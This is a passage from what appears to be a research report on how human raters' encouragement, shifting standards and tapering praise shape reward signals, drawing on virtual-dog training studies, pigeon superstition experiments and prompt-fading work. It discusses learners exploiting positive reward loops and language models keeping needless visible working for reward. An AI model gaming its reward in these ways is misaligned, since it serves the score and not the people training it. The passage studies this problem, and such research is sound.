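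Knox and colleagues partly fixed the problem by including steps after the end of the task, which always earn 0, in the stretches they compared. These steps gave the values a reference point and brought the highest value in each situation closer to 0, though not all the way. Knox and colleagues still warn that the method often creates an arbitrary bias towards either finishing a task or continuing it.

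Language models usually avoid this problem because developers score each response separately. Adding the same amount to every score then doesn't change which responses score highest. The problem could return if developers trained a model to maximise its total score over a long conversation. If every turn earned a positive score, training would reward the model for keeping the conversation going.

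The proof that the optimal advantage is safe doesn't cover encouragement, because the proof requires the best action in every situation to score exactly 0. The optimal advantage can never exceed 0, because no action beats the best policy. But encouragement can, because it compares the learner with itself, and in the maths example it gives +5 and +10. This is a deduction from the definitions, since Knox and colleagues didn't study encouragement. The methods of Cho and colleagues and Kim and colleagues have the same gap. They allow for a learner that changes, but still compare its behaviour with the best possible.

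But positive feedback doesn't create a loop by itself. Suppose an untrained dog never leaves the field, but goes into the house 40% of the time if someone puts it by the door. Going in is worth 10, so being in the field is worth 0 and being by the door is worth 4. If the door is one step from the field, the step to the door has an advantage of +4 and the step back has −4. They have to cancel because the exact advantage for any one fixed policy is the true reward plus a potential-based bonus.

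Encouragement is rarely so exact. An owner might praise the step forward but ignore the step back to avoid discouraging the dog, and each lap would then earn a total reward of +4. Pooling ratings unevenly across training could have a similar effect. Both steps have an advantage of 0 once the dog reliably gets home from either place, so if most ratings of forward steps came from early in training and most ratings of backward steps from later, the average praise would outweigh the average criticism.

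### Raters whose standards change

Raters can change their standards even when they aren't trying to encourage anyone. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), people grading a language model's outputs added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted old criteria to fit what the model did. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that some of raters' judgements don't reflect any underlying preference.

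*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) measured one such change. Two people judged whether examples of a rhetorical device in research papers were annoying. One of them found 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on a different day. The examples came in random order, so the change affected all groups of papers alike and distorted comparisons between them less. The pooled ratings in the maths example lacked this protection because a learner's early answers necessarily come first. Developers could restore some of it by asking raters to judge old answers again, mixed in with new ones.

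The wording of the question can also affect the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to judge paths by partial return or by regret. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes", instead of which path people preferred, shifted answers slightly but significantly towards partial return (nine people in each group). Asking which path reflected better decision-making didn't produce a significant shift towards regret. Teaching people to use either standard worked in the original task, but the training on regret didn't carry over to a new task, perhaps because regret was tiring to apply. The participants weren't trying to teach a learner, so it is still unclear whether asking about final quality would stop raters from rewarding progress.

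When standards have changed, developers must choose which to train on. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows that training on someone's initial preferences can cause "reward lock-in", where the system keeps serving those preferences and may even hinder the person from changing them. The paper compares eight ways of handling changing preferences and finds flaws in all of them, partly because it is often unclear whether a person's earlier or later self should decide. Temporary encouragement is an easier case because the trainers never meant their early praise to be the final standard, so their later judgements should count for more.

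*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) puts this idea into practice by giving older comparisons exponentially less weight. According to the summary in *Controllable AI* (2026), this method has a proven limit on how much it loses when preferences drift, while standard direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, gets worse. In the maths example, the direct method regains its lead only if an early rating counts for less than about 12% of a late one.

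However, discarding old data can make a reward model worse. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model over four rounds, collecting new comparisons in each. Reward models trained on the comparisons from every round did much better than those trained only on the latest. But the comparisons came from a larger reward model instead of human raters, and its standard never changed. The experiment shows why developers might want to pool their data, but it couldn't measure the harm that pooling does when standards change.

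Developers might be able to keep the old data if they can measure how far the standard has moved. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes measuring this in language-model graders with a fixed set of items and human labels. If the grader's scores for those items move, the grader must have changed. Developers could similarly ask human raters to rate the same old answers from time to time. If a trial-and-error answer fell from +5 to −5, they would know that the baseline had risen by 10. Adding 10 to the late ratings would recover the true values of 5 and 10. This works only if raters have become stricter about every answer by the same amount, so it wouldn't remove special encouragement for one kind of answer.

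Some recent methods raise the standard on purpose. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoRubrics* that fixed grading criteria stop being useful once most answers meet them. They train a second model to write criteria that separate the policy's current answers, and they reward this second model for staying close to rubrics prepared in advance. This avoids the pooling problem for the policy, because the method compares each answer only with others graded at the same time. In tests that included health questions, the method did better than training with fixed rubrics.

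*LegalEvolver* (2026), which trains a model to predict court judgments, changes its criteria less often, revising them only between rounds of policy updates. Scores within a round therefore follow one standard, but a score of 5 in one round may not mean the same as a 5 in the next. Developers who later trained a single reward model on scores from several rounds would need to record which round each score came from.

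## Experiments on how people reward a learner

The calculations in the last section assumed that people praise a learner for progress and rate it more strictly as it improves. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested this assumption by asking people to train simple virtual learners. Most of the learners were cartoon dogs, and most of the trainers were online workers paid small sums to take part.

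### Praise for a loop through the garden

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 39 people to teach a dog to reach a house by a path and stay out of the garden. The dog started in the bottom-left corner of a nine-tile grid, and the house was in the top-right. The path ran up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles were garden. Each person rated 24 single moves, which covered every possible step from every tile, and each move was by a different dog. The rating slider ran from a mild shock (−1) through a scolding, no response (0) and "Good dog!" to a few treats (+1).

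The researchers then added up the ratings for a six-step loop. The dog walks up, up and right along the path, goes down twice through the garden, and steps left to where it started. If a trainer scolds the two garden steps at −0.5 each and praises the other four at +0.5 each, the loop earns +1. The trainers' actual ratings averaged +1.20 for the loop, and 36 of the 39 people gave it a net reward, making it a positive cycle. About nine in ten trainers also thought a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing, so they didn't expect the scoldings to outweigh the praise.

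The ratings fell into two main patterns, with 17 people in each. One group rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. The other rewarded any step that stayed on the path, even a step away from the door, so a dog could have earned endless rewards by pacing back and forth. Few people in this second group had misunderstood the task, since 12 of the 17 had mentioned getting to the house when they described the goal beforehand. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching an easier rule first, such as "stay on the path". If so, their rewards were encouragement, because they would have asked for more later. But they might instead have expected the dog to learn which kinds of tile were allowed, and ratings of single moves by 24 different dogs can't show which explanation is right.

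Four years later, the same group (Ho, Cushman and colleagues) published a fuller set of experiments in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). They checked whether the type of reward made a difference. Of 80 new participants, half could give only physical feedback, such as biscuits, rubs and shocks, and half could only praise or scold. The ratings contained at least one positive cycle for 36 of the 40 people giving physical feedback and 35 of the 40 giving verbal feedback.

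### Praise after the dog has learned

People have no reason to taper their praise for a dog they will see only once, so in their second experiment Ho and colleagues had 37 people each train one dog over eight "game days". The trainers believed the dog was responding to them, but the researchers had fixed its moves in advance. It improved over the first five days, performed perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the loop through the garden on day eight. The trainers expected a bonus that depended on how well the dog later did on its own, which gave them a reason to wean it off praise.

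Praise for correct steps fell between days three and eight but stayed positive, and 24 of the 37 people still gave the loop a net reward. The average net reward was +0.67, a little over half the average in the first experiment.

Two perfect days may be too few for a trainer to stop praising correct steps. In the 2019 paper, Ho and colleagues gave another 41 people a dog that performed perfectly for seven days in a row before it walked the loop. These trainers gave the loop an average of +0.19, too close to zero to count as a clear net reward. Their praise for a correct step along the path was still about +0.43, slightly below "Good dog!" on the scale. It had been falling by about 0.05 a day, and at that rate would have taken roughly nine more days to reach zero.

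Some of this remaining praise was probably not encouragement. A step along the path is correct by the final standard, so a trainer who ignored the dog's progress would keep praising such steps. The decline in praise is better evidence that people respond to progress, but it was slow compared with the dog's improvement.

Trainers also judged the dog's ability more accurately than its improvement. In the eight-day experiment, their daily ratings of its ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability, but the correlation for improvement was 0.44. Someone who means to reward improvement may therefore often reward the dog on the wrong days.

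### The same move after different histories

The experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues separates encouragement from evaluation more cleanly, because the move that people rated was mediocre. Online workers had to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They first learned whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and saw examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. Each dog behaved in its usual way for two rounds. In the third round every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared how workers rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

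| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating | Rating predicted by the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad: walked through the green tiles | +9.8 | +24 | Positive |
| Alright: took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 | Zero |
| Good: took the shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 | Negative |

So one group praised the same step that the other two punished, but individual trainers varied a lot. The mean for the bad dog is well below the median because some trainers punished the step even when it was an improvement.

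The feedback given to the alright dog doesn't match the advantage. Trainers punished this dog, on average more harshly than the good dog, although the difference between those two groups could be due to chance. A simpler description fits all three rows. People judged the detour by the final standard, under which it is a mistake, but made an exception for a dog that had been doing worse.

People may be kinder about everything a struggling dog does, or only about the intermediate step toward the goal. Comparisons between actions would cancel out the first kind of leniency but not the second, so the effect on a reward model depends on which kind it is. The experiment doesn't show which, because each trainer's dog took the same first step in the last round, so there was no better step to compare it with.

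### Motivation, and rewards given in advance

People sometimes reward a learner for something it hasn't done yet. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake. The trainers could teach Sophie only by sending rewards between −1 and +1, which they could do at any time, either for the situation in general or for one object, such as the bowl.

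Although the instructions described these rewards as feedback, 15 of the 18 people rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf in front of Sophie before it had been used in the recipe. Thomaz and colleagues concluded that these people were trying to guide Sophie towards an object she should use next. Her learning algorithm could not represent guidance, so it credited each reward to whatever she had just done, such as turning to face the shelf.

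Trainers also praised more than they criticised. On average, 70% of their rewards were positive, and most trainers favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was getting much right. They may have wanted to motivate her, and several said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from praise. Or they may have given up on criticism because it seemed to have no effect.

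Later versions of the game provide some support for both explanations. Thomaz and Breazeal reported them in a 2008 paper that MacQuarrie (2012) summarises. When Sophie could undo a bad move, people were less inclined to feel that she was ignoring their criticism, and she learned faster. When people could reward Sophie herself as well as the situation around her, their praise and criticism became more balanced. According to Cederborg, Grover and colleagues in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), the 2008 paper showed that people were less likely to use the evaluation channel for encouragement when they had a separate button for motivation. This suggests that at least some of the extra praise had been encouragement, and that people will keep encouragement out of their evaluations if they can give it separately.

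Criticism can also carry more than one message. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal report in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* that criticism concerns both what the learner has done and what the trainer wants it to do next.

How much people prefer praise to punishment depends on who they are. Loftin, Peng and colleagues, in *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014), had people train a virtual dog to chase rats away. In 218 of 227 training sessions, the trainer explicitly rewarded more than half of the dog's correct moves, and in 128 the trainer did not respond to at least half of its mistakes. But some of these trainers came from dog-training groups, including one devoted to positive reinforcement. When the researchers repeated the study with online workers, most also punished mistakes.

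### Tapering and fatigue

The two experiments in which people trained one dog for many days are good evidence that trainers taper their praise. Cederborg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people stopped rewarding an agent once it appeared to have learned its task.

Some studies did not find that feedback tapers off. Thomaz and colleagues expected it to drop as people got used to the game, but it rose. By the third quarter of training, many people were sending about one reward for every action Sophie took. The researchers think people became keener when they realised their feedback was working, since Sophie's progress often showed only after she failed and started again. Loftin and colleagues also found little tapering. In their first study, trainers began 135 sessions by rewarding most correct moves, and in 131 of them they were still doing so at the end. This measure is coarse,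 because a trainer who went from rewarding 95% of correct moves to 55% would count as unchanged.

The results may not conflict. In both of these studies, people decided when training was finished, and they probably stopped around when they would have started to taper their rewards. Ho and colleagues, by contrast, had their trainers continue for days after the dog had mastered the path.

MacGlashan and colleagues point out that fatigue could also explain tapering, since a bored trainer and an attentive one who sees no need to comment will both give less feedback. In the dog experiments by Ho and colleagues, people had to submit a rating before they could continue, but the slider started at zero, so a tired person could leave it near there. Fatigue explains the change of sign in the experiment with good and bad dogs much less well, because all three groups had done the same amount of work and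 tiredness doesn't turn praise into punishment.

One way to separate the two explanations is to let the learner get worse, since an attentive trainer should then start commenting again. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar experiment in which people trained programs to play Tetris. Some of the programs were designed to choose worse moves when their trainer's feedback became less frequent. Across all trainers, this made no significant difference to how often they gave feedback. Among those who had trained their program well, it seemed to bring back some feedback, but the comparison was between groups of 10 and 16 people and was not statistically significant.

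The remedy for tapering depends on its cause. Shorter sessions would help if raters taper because they are tired. Raters who taper because the learner has improved would do so even when rested, so developers would need to record how good the learner was at the time of each rating.

### Incentive or comment

Trainers might think of rewards as incentives that the learner will try to maximize, or as comments on whether each move was right, from which they expect the learner to work out what they want. The ratings for the garden loop are a bad mistake as incentives but make good sense as comments, since each step along the path is right and each step into the garden is wrong.

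But people may intend to set incentives and fail to notice the loop. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that even reinforcement learning specialists often create loops by accident, so their last experiments let trainers watch a learner exploit one. They ran the experiment three times, with 180 people each time, and each person trained one of six learning algorithms for ten game days. Four algorithms tried to maximise reward, and the other two treated each rating as evidence about which behaviour the trainer wanted.

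All six algorithms learned to stay on the path. The two that treated ratings as evidence usually reached the house, while those that maximised reward often stayed on the path collecting praise. People didn't praise path steps any less as a result. In the first run, they gave slightly more praise to the algorithms that planned ahead. Those algorithms were also harder to train than the ones that learned only by trial and error. The results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex, and people had to guide him to the bathroom without letting him cross the carpet.

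In simulations, all six algorithms eventually learned the task from a trainer that punished wrong moves and gave a large reward only at the house. But few people discovered this strategy. In the 2015 experiment with single moves, Ho and colleagues found only one person out of 39 whose ratings fitted a learner that maximises reward.

I think these results favour the view that people use reward mainly to comment on what the learner did. People kept praising the right steps even when the praise was visibly failing, which would be odd if they were setting incentives. Still, some trainers may have seen the problem but couldn't think of a solution within ten short days.

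The view also doesn't explain why people praise a step away from the door, or why they praise a correct step less once the dog has learned it. If praise only meant "that was right", they would do neither. Ho and colleagues note both problems and suggest that a better model would include what the teacher thinks the learner already knows. The two uses of reward also overlap. Praise can signal that a move was right partly because it is pleasant, and it is hard to imagine a trainer using electric shocks to signal the same thing.

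A person who uses praise as a comment relies on the learner to understand its purpose. Human learners can do this. Ho and colleagues describe studies in which people took praise as a bad sign if they believed the teacher already knew how able they were, presumably because it suggested that the teacher expected little of them. A learning algorithm that receives only a number can't discount praise this way unless its designers give it information about the teacher.

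### From virtual dogs to paid raters

Loftin and colleagues gave online workers the same training task but showed the learner as a dog, a robot, a snake or a plain arrow. In 83% to 88% of cases, depending on the picture, the trainer both rewarded most correct moves and punished most mistakes. People don't seem to have been gentle just because the learner looked like a pet, so it may matter less than it seems that people who rate chatbot answers aren't training a dog.

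Paid raters may also not feel they are teaching anyone. In another Tetris experiment, Knox and colleagues told 27 people that the program was learning from their feedback and 30 others that they were critiquing a recording, though the program was learning in both cases. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and the programs they trained played about equally well. A statistical comparison favoured "no difference" by more than four to one on both measures. This is the closest of these experiments to the work of a paid rater, but the researchers didn't test whether either group gave credit for improvement.

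Raters' instructions probably matter more than how they see their role. Cederborg and colleagues had 26 people judge recorded games of Pac-Man, and used the judgements to help train a program. On one of the two boards, the program averaged 354 points during training without any help. Judgements made under open-ended instructions raised the average to 413, but when people believed that silence would count as a sign that the program had made no mistake, their judgements raised it only to 371. The same people had judged the same moves both times, on boards mirrored so that nobody would recognise them. If an instruction about silence can make this much difference, a line about effort or improvement in a rater's guidelines could presumably have a large effect too.

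The biggest difference is that the people who praised a bad dog's detour had seen how it used to behave, whereas a chatbot rater often sees a text prompt and two answers without being told which version of the model wrote them. This limits how much raters can adjust their ratings to the model's progress, although someone who rates the same model for weeks may well come to expect more from it.

Experiments with virtual dogs are least informative about effort, because a step on a grid is right or wrong and doesn't show how hard the dog tried. A written answer can appear to show a lot of effort through its length or visible working, and a rater could reward that without knowing anything about the model's history. The 2025 experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues and the 2026 study of annoying phrases don't fill this gap, because neither involved a learner that people might want to encourage.

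The good-dog, bad-dog experiment would be easy to adapt. Researchers could show raters two wrong answers to a maths problem, one a bare guess and the other with some sensible working. They would tell half the raters that an early version of the model wrote both answers, and the other half that a finished product did. They would also include pairs with a wrong answer that has working and a correct answer that has none. If the raters who were told about an early version chose the answers with working more often than the other raters did, they would be giving credit for progress, and the size of the gap would show how much of that credit ends up in the reward model.

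## Animal experiments on accidental reinforcement

Adventitious reinforcement is the strengthening of a behaviour that merely happened to precede a reward. For example, an owner might praise a dog for coming home through the flower beds, where it always finds its dinner at the door soon afterwards. The dog would get the same dinner by the straight path, but if a reward strengthens whatever came just before it, the dinner could keep the detour going long after the praise stops. Psychologists have studied this effect mostly in hungry pigeons, and they still disagree about how much it explains.

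### Food every 15 seconds

The classic demonstration is B. F. Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). Skinner kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, regardless of what the bird was doing.

Six of the eight birds developed a repeated movement so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting it. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies from side to side, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. None of these movements had been noticeable before the regular feeding began.

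Skinner explained the rituals as a loop. The bird happens to be doing something when the food appears, so it does that more often. It is then more likely to be doing the same thing when the next meal arrives, which strengthens the behaviour again.

A simple calculation shows how quickly accidental reinforcement could work. Suppose a bird has ten equally likely behaviours, each with a weight of 1, and every meal adds 5 to the weight of whatever the bird is doing. The first meal raises one behaviour from 10% of the bird's time to 6/15, or 40%. If the second meal comes during the same behaviour, its share rises to 55%. Across many birds, each behaviour still takes up 10% of the time on average, because the first meal is equally likely to come during any of the ten. This fits the earlier result that equal rewards do not shift a policy on average. A single learner can still change a lot by chance,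 and different learners should develop different habits.

A ritual is more likely to form when the interval between meals is short, for two reasons. Just after eating, pigeons all stand near the hopper and face it, but ten seconds later they may be anywhere in the cage, so a short interval makes it more likely that consecutive meals will follow the same behaviour. A long interval also gives the bird more time to repeat the behaviour without food, which weakens it. Skinner found 15 seconds very effective and one minute much less so, although he could lengthen the interval to two minutes once a ritual was established.

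One bird, fed every minute, developed a hop from its right foot to its left. After Skinner stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. Behaviours rewarded only occasionally are often slow to extinguish, as the next section discusses. The hop returned when feeding resumed. After a second round of extinction, feeding led the bird to walk about the cage instead, and it never hopped again. Skinner's account predicts this kind of change, because food that happens to follow a different behaviour can reinforce that behaviour.

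### Cues that mean nothing

Accidental reinforcement can also tie a behaviour to an irrelevant cue. In 1957, W. H. Morse and Skinner trained a pigeon to peck an orange disc for food, which came only about once every 30 minutes. Once an hour, a blue light lit the disc for four minutes. The light was unrelated to the food, but the pecking rate came to depend on it. In some cases pecking sped up under the blue light, and in others it fell to a low level.

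Food was so rare that only about one blue period in eight would have included a meal, so a few coincidences could have made blue look like a good or bad sign. In *Some Discriminative Functions of An Incidental Stimulus Adventitiously Associated with Reinforcement*, Cuellar (1972) repeated the experiment with two pigeons, a red light and food about once a minute. Both birds pecked faster during the red light at some stages and slower at others. One bird's response was fairly stable, while the other's kept changing direction. Cuellar attributed the faster pecking to periods when food happened to come often during the red light. The slower pecking probably began as a reaction to the light itself, and accidental rewards then maintained it.

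The faster pecking may have another explanation. If a light on a pecking disc regularly comes on just before food, pigeons start pecking the disc even when pecking earns nothing. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, argue that studies using coloured lights, including Morse and Skinner's, didn't rule this out. The experiments therefore suggest but don't establish how irrelevant cues gain control of behaviour. This report discusses the same question later for cues that trigger tool calls in language models.

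### Why the birds behaved alike

If Skinner's loop is correct, birds should differ from one another, and the behaviour that most often coincides with food should become dominant. Later researchers could check both predictions.

In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) tested both with six pigeons. An observer pressed buttons to record what each bird did throughout the interval between meals. Four birds received free food, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged 8 seconds. The other two had to peck a disc for it.

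For the first few sessions, three of the four birds given free food spent most of their time with their heads in the food hopper. This behaviour coincided with food most often, so by Skinner's account it should have grown stronger, but it abruptly gave way to pecking at the wall around the hopper. *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)* (Steele, 2019) describes one bird that had its head in the hopper for more than 90% of the last two seconds before food during its first seven sessions, then switched to pecking in the eighth. Once a bird began to peck just before food arrived, it never switched to another behaviour, even over as many as 140 further sessions.

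Staddon and Simmelhag thought the birds had learned when food was due. Pigeons peck at food, so they came to peck when they expected it, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal for food. More varied behaviour, such as circling and wing-flapping, tended to occur soon after a meal, when no food was coming. Some of Skinner's rituals may have been of this sort. If so, food rarely followed them closely enough to reinforce them. Staddon and Simmelhag acknowledged that anticipation didn't explain every case.

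*The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (Timberlake and Lucas, 1985) then reported nine experiments whose results conflicted with both accounts. Nearly all the pigeons behaved alike, but they rarely pecked. After eating, they often circled away, then returned to the hopper wall, where they stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads, bumped the wall with their breasts and scratched at it.

Several of the experiments tested directly whether accidental rewards were responsible:

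- After 12 sessions without food, four birds had stopped moving almost entirely. When free food returned, so did the same behaviour at the wall, unlike the new ritual in Skinner's bird.
- In another experiment, the birds lost their next meal if they spent time near the hopper. All four still developed the wall behaviour at first, and one kept it up. The others switched to standing further away or circling, both of which other birds had already done without any such penalty.
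- When Timberlake and Lucas moved the hopper to the middle of the floor, two of four birds mostly walked around it with their heads down, as pigeons do when they search the ground for seed.

Timberlake and Lucas concluded that regularly delivered food sets off the pigeon's existing ways of looking for food, and that the surroundings affect which ones appear. They suspected that Skinner had noticed the differences between his birds but missed what they had in common. This is hard to check because, as Steele points out, Skinner's report omits the number of sessions and how close to the food each response occurred.

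Fernandez and Timberlake (2020), in *Superstition revisited*, extended the work to male and female pigeons, roller pigeons, ring-necked doves and bantam chickens. They found no rituals peculiar to individual birds. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, the chickens almost exclusively scratched and pecked at the floor, which is how their wild relatives forage.

Accidental reinforcement might still play a part. Cuellar describes a suggestion by the psychologist Richard Herrnstein that it only strengthens whatever an animal already tends to do. In the calculation with ten behaviours, this would mean giving some of them much larger starting weights, so most birds would end up with similar habits. But larger weights don't explain why a behaviour that was already dominant suddenly disappeared even though food kept following it, or why birds approached the hopper when doing so made them lose food.

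### When a trained behaviour no longer earns the food

Encouragement differs from Skinner's experiment because the trainer initially rewards the behaviour on purpose. A closer comparison is with animals that first had to do something to get food and later got it whatever they did.

Herrnstein and Morse trained a pigeon to peck a disc for food, which was available every 11 seconds. After nine sessions, the food came at the same interval whether or not the bird pecked. Cuellar reports that pecking declined slightly but continued at a substantial rate over 21 daily sessions. This persistence may require very little training. In *Superstitious Key Pecking After Three Peck‐Produced Reinforcements*, Neuringer (1970) found that pigeons that had earned food with only three pecks kept pecking when the food became free, and another team repeated the result in 1989.

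Pecking is a special case because pigeons peck at food anyway. Timberlake and Lucas briefly trained two pigeons to peck the hopper wall and two to turn in circles, then delivered food regardless of what the birds did. Both behaviours declined rapidly as other behaviour replaced them. Timberlake and Lucas suggested that pecking lasts longer in other studies because those birds had a lit disc to peck at, and often much more training.

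A better test uses a behaviour that pigeons have no natural reason to perform. In *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*, Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988) used cameras to track three pigeons' heads and a computer to deliver food, training the birds to raise their heads into an invisible sphere 3 centimetres across near the back of the chamber. None of the birds had done this before training, even when food came regardless of what they did. When food again came regardless of their behaviour, all three birds still tended to head for the target area after eating, even after 20 to 33 sessions. But they spent the last few seconds before each meal at the hopper wall, as they had before training. The trained behaviour survived in part, even though a different behaviour now came between it and the food.

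Reviewers disagree about how typical this is. Eldridge and colleagues say the behaviour usually continues at a reduced level. Ingvarsson and Fernandez call such effects "rare and fleeting", and point to studies in which pecking fell almost to zero even though food still came at the same intervals. They all agree that behaviour usually weakens when reward no longer depends on it, which wouldn't happen if closeness in time between behaviour and reward were all that mattered.

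Some researchers still think closeness in time is the basic mechanism. López-Tolsa and Pellón (2025), in *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior*, argue that a reward can strengthen any behaviour that happens close to it and suits the species and the surroundings. They describe rats that received a pellet every two minutes and could drink only during the last 30 seconds before it. The rats came to drink heavily then, although rats usually do this soon after eating. But it also matters whether the behaviour produces the reward. In another of their examples, rats that could bring the next pellet forward by licking a water spout licked about four times as much as rats that got pellets at the same moments but had no control over them.

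Animals may partly notice when they have no control. In a 1978 experiment by Peter Killeen, pigeons chose between two discs to report whether their peck had just turned off a light. They were right 80% to 90% of the time. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (2023), repeated the test with other events and found that pigeons were least accurate when the event was food.

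### Experiments with people

People don't readily develop rituals in the laboratory either. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe a study by Koichi Ono in which 20 students could operate three levers, but rewards arrived regardless of what they did. Only three students developed a consistent superstition. Even those superstitions might not come from reinforcement alone, because people can also invent theories about what produces a reward.

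An unnecessary step seems to persist longer when a useful one follows it. Catania and Cutts (1963), in *Experimental Control of Superstitious Responding in Humans*, gave people two buttons, only one of which ever earned a reward. Many also kept pressing the useless button, because they often pressed it just before a press on the other button was rewarded. When the researchers imposed a delay between a press on the useless button and any reward from the other, the useless presses decreased or stopped. A model could likewise keep writing visible working that contributes nothing to its answer, if it writes that working just before correct answers.

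Clinical work is a tougher test, because therapists use free rewards to reduce problem behaviour. If a child hurts himself to get attention, for example, they may give him attention on a timer instead. This could accidentally reinforce the self-harm, since the attention will sometimes arrive just after he has hurt himself. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that the treatment usually works well and that accidental reinforcement seems to be rare.

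### What carries over to learned rewards

Reward can maintain a behaviour even when the reward doesn't depend on it, though often only weakly or briefly. Which behaviours an animal acquires depends heavily on what it already tends to do. The argument that encouragement can outlast its purpose relies only on the first finding, because trainers have already taught the model to show its working. Once they stop rewarding the working, correct answers still earn reward, and that reward still follows the working. If a reward model keeps scoring the working highly, the reward does depend on it, so the argument doesn't need accidental reinforcement.

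The pigeon experiments give little support to the prediction that training will turn coincidences into arbitrary rituals, which would need much more evidence. They suggest looking first at what a model tended to do before the feedback training began. A model whose earlier training included many worked solutions may learn to include unnecessary working more easily than it would learn a less familiar habit, although this is an inference from experiments on birds.

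Training methods also differ from Skinner's loop. Under GLM-5's group averaging, a reward that every attempt receives strengthens nothing. Accidental reinforcement can still happen when only some attempts succeed. If two of eight attempts get the right answer and both happen to include a pointless check, training strengthens the check. Over many problems these accidents should mostly cancel out, because successful attempts will just as often lack the check.

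An established habit may last longer in a model than in a pigeon. Regular food kept triggering foraging in the pigeons, which competed with their trained behaviour. A model's needless working may face no such competition.

Persistence alone doesn't show that a behaviour has become a terminal goal, because Skinner's bird could have hopped 10,000 times out of habit. Better evidence would be an animal that learns something new for the chance to perform the behaviour. Staddon and Simmelhag cite work by John Falk in which animals did this for activities that intermittent food had induced. Steele's example is rats that pressed a lever for water between meals, though they weren't short of it. But rats drink anyway, so this doesn't show that reward can make them work for the chance to perform an arbitrary behaviour.

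## Teaching and laboratory studies of prompts, shaping and the withdrawal of reward

Unlike the clock that fed Skinner's pigeons, teachers choose what to reward, and many also plan how they will stop rewarding it. Behaviour analysts have studied this withdrawal closely, mostly with autistic children and other learners with developmental disabilities. Their studies are small, often with three or four learners, but they follow each learner session by session, so they show what happens when help or reward ends.

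### Moving control from the prompt to the task

*EBP Brief Packet* (Sam, 2024), a guide for teachers, cites a 2020 review that found 140 studies supporting the use of teaching prompts, 133 of which tracked individual learners. But the learner must eventually respond without the prompt.

Suppose the dog's owner wants it to set off for the house whenever she opens the field gate. At first the dog ignores the open gate, but a tug on the lead gets it moving. She opens the gate, tugs, and gives the dog a biscuit when it sets off. Over many repetitions she tugs more and more gently, until the dog sets off at the sight of the open gate alone. Behaviour analysts call this a transfer of stimulus control, because the gate now triggers the behaviour that used to need the tug.

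With most-to-least help, the teacher begins with enough help to make success almost certain, then gradually reduces it. The owner might guide the dog all the way with the lead, then only tug the lead, then only touch it. She reduces the help once the dog does well at the current level, and goes back a level if it starts making mistakes. This prevents many errors, but it can slow a learner who needed less help to begin with.

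Least-to-most help first gives the learner a chance to respond alone. *RECALL prompting hierarchy improves responsiveness for autistic children* describes a typical sequence. An adult asks what the dog in a story did. If the child doesn't answer or gets it wrong, the adult repeats the question and lays out three pictures, of a dog running, jumping and swimming. If the child then answers wrongly or doesn't answer within ten seconds, the adult takes away an incorrect picture and asks again with the remaining two. If that fails too, the adult gives the answer.

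In time delay, the teacher keeps the prompt the same but gives it later. At first the prompt comes with the task, and the learner can only follow it. Then the teacher waits a second, then longer, so that the learner has time to respond first. One programme multiplied the delay by 1.5 each time and rounded it, giving delays of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and 18 seconds.

*A Review of Prompt-Fading Procedures* examined 46 experiments, most of which compared prompt-fading methods with one another, and found that all the methods generally worked. Changing the materials, for example by printing the right word larger and then shrinking it, worked better than helping with the response itself.

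### When the learner waits for help

Sometimes the transfer fails, and the learner responds correctly only after the prompt, which is called prompt dependence. Schreibman, Dawson and colleagues (2015) write in *Naturalistic Developmental Behavioral Interventions* that highly structured teaching of autistic children sometimes produced this dependence. This was one reason researchers developed teaching methods built around play and daily routines.

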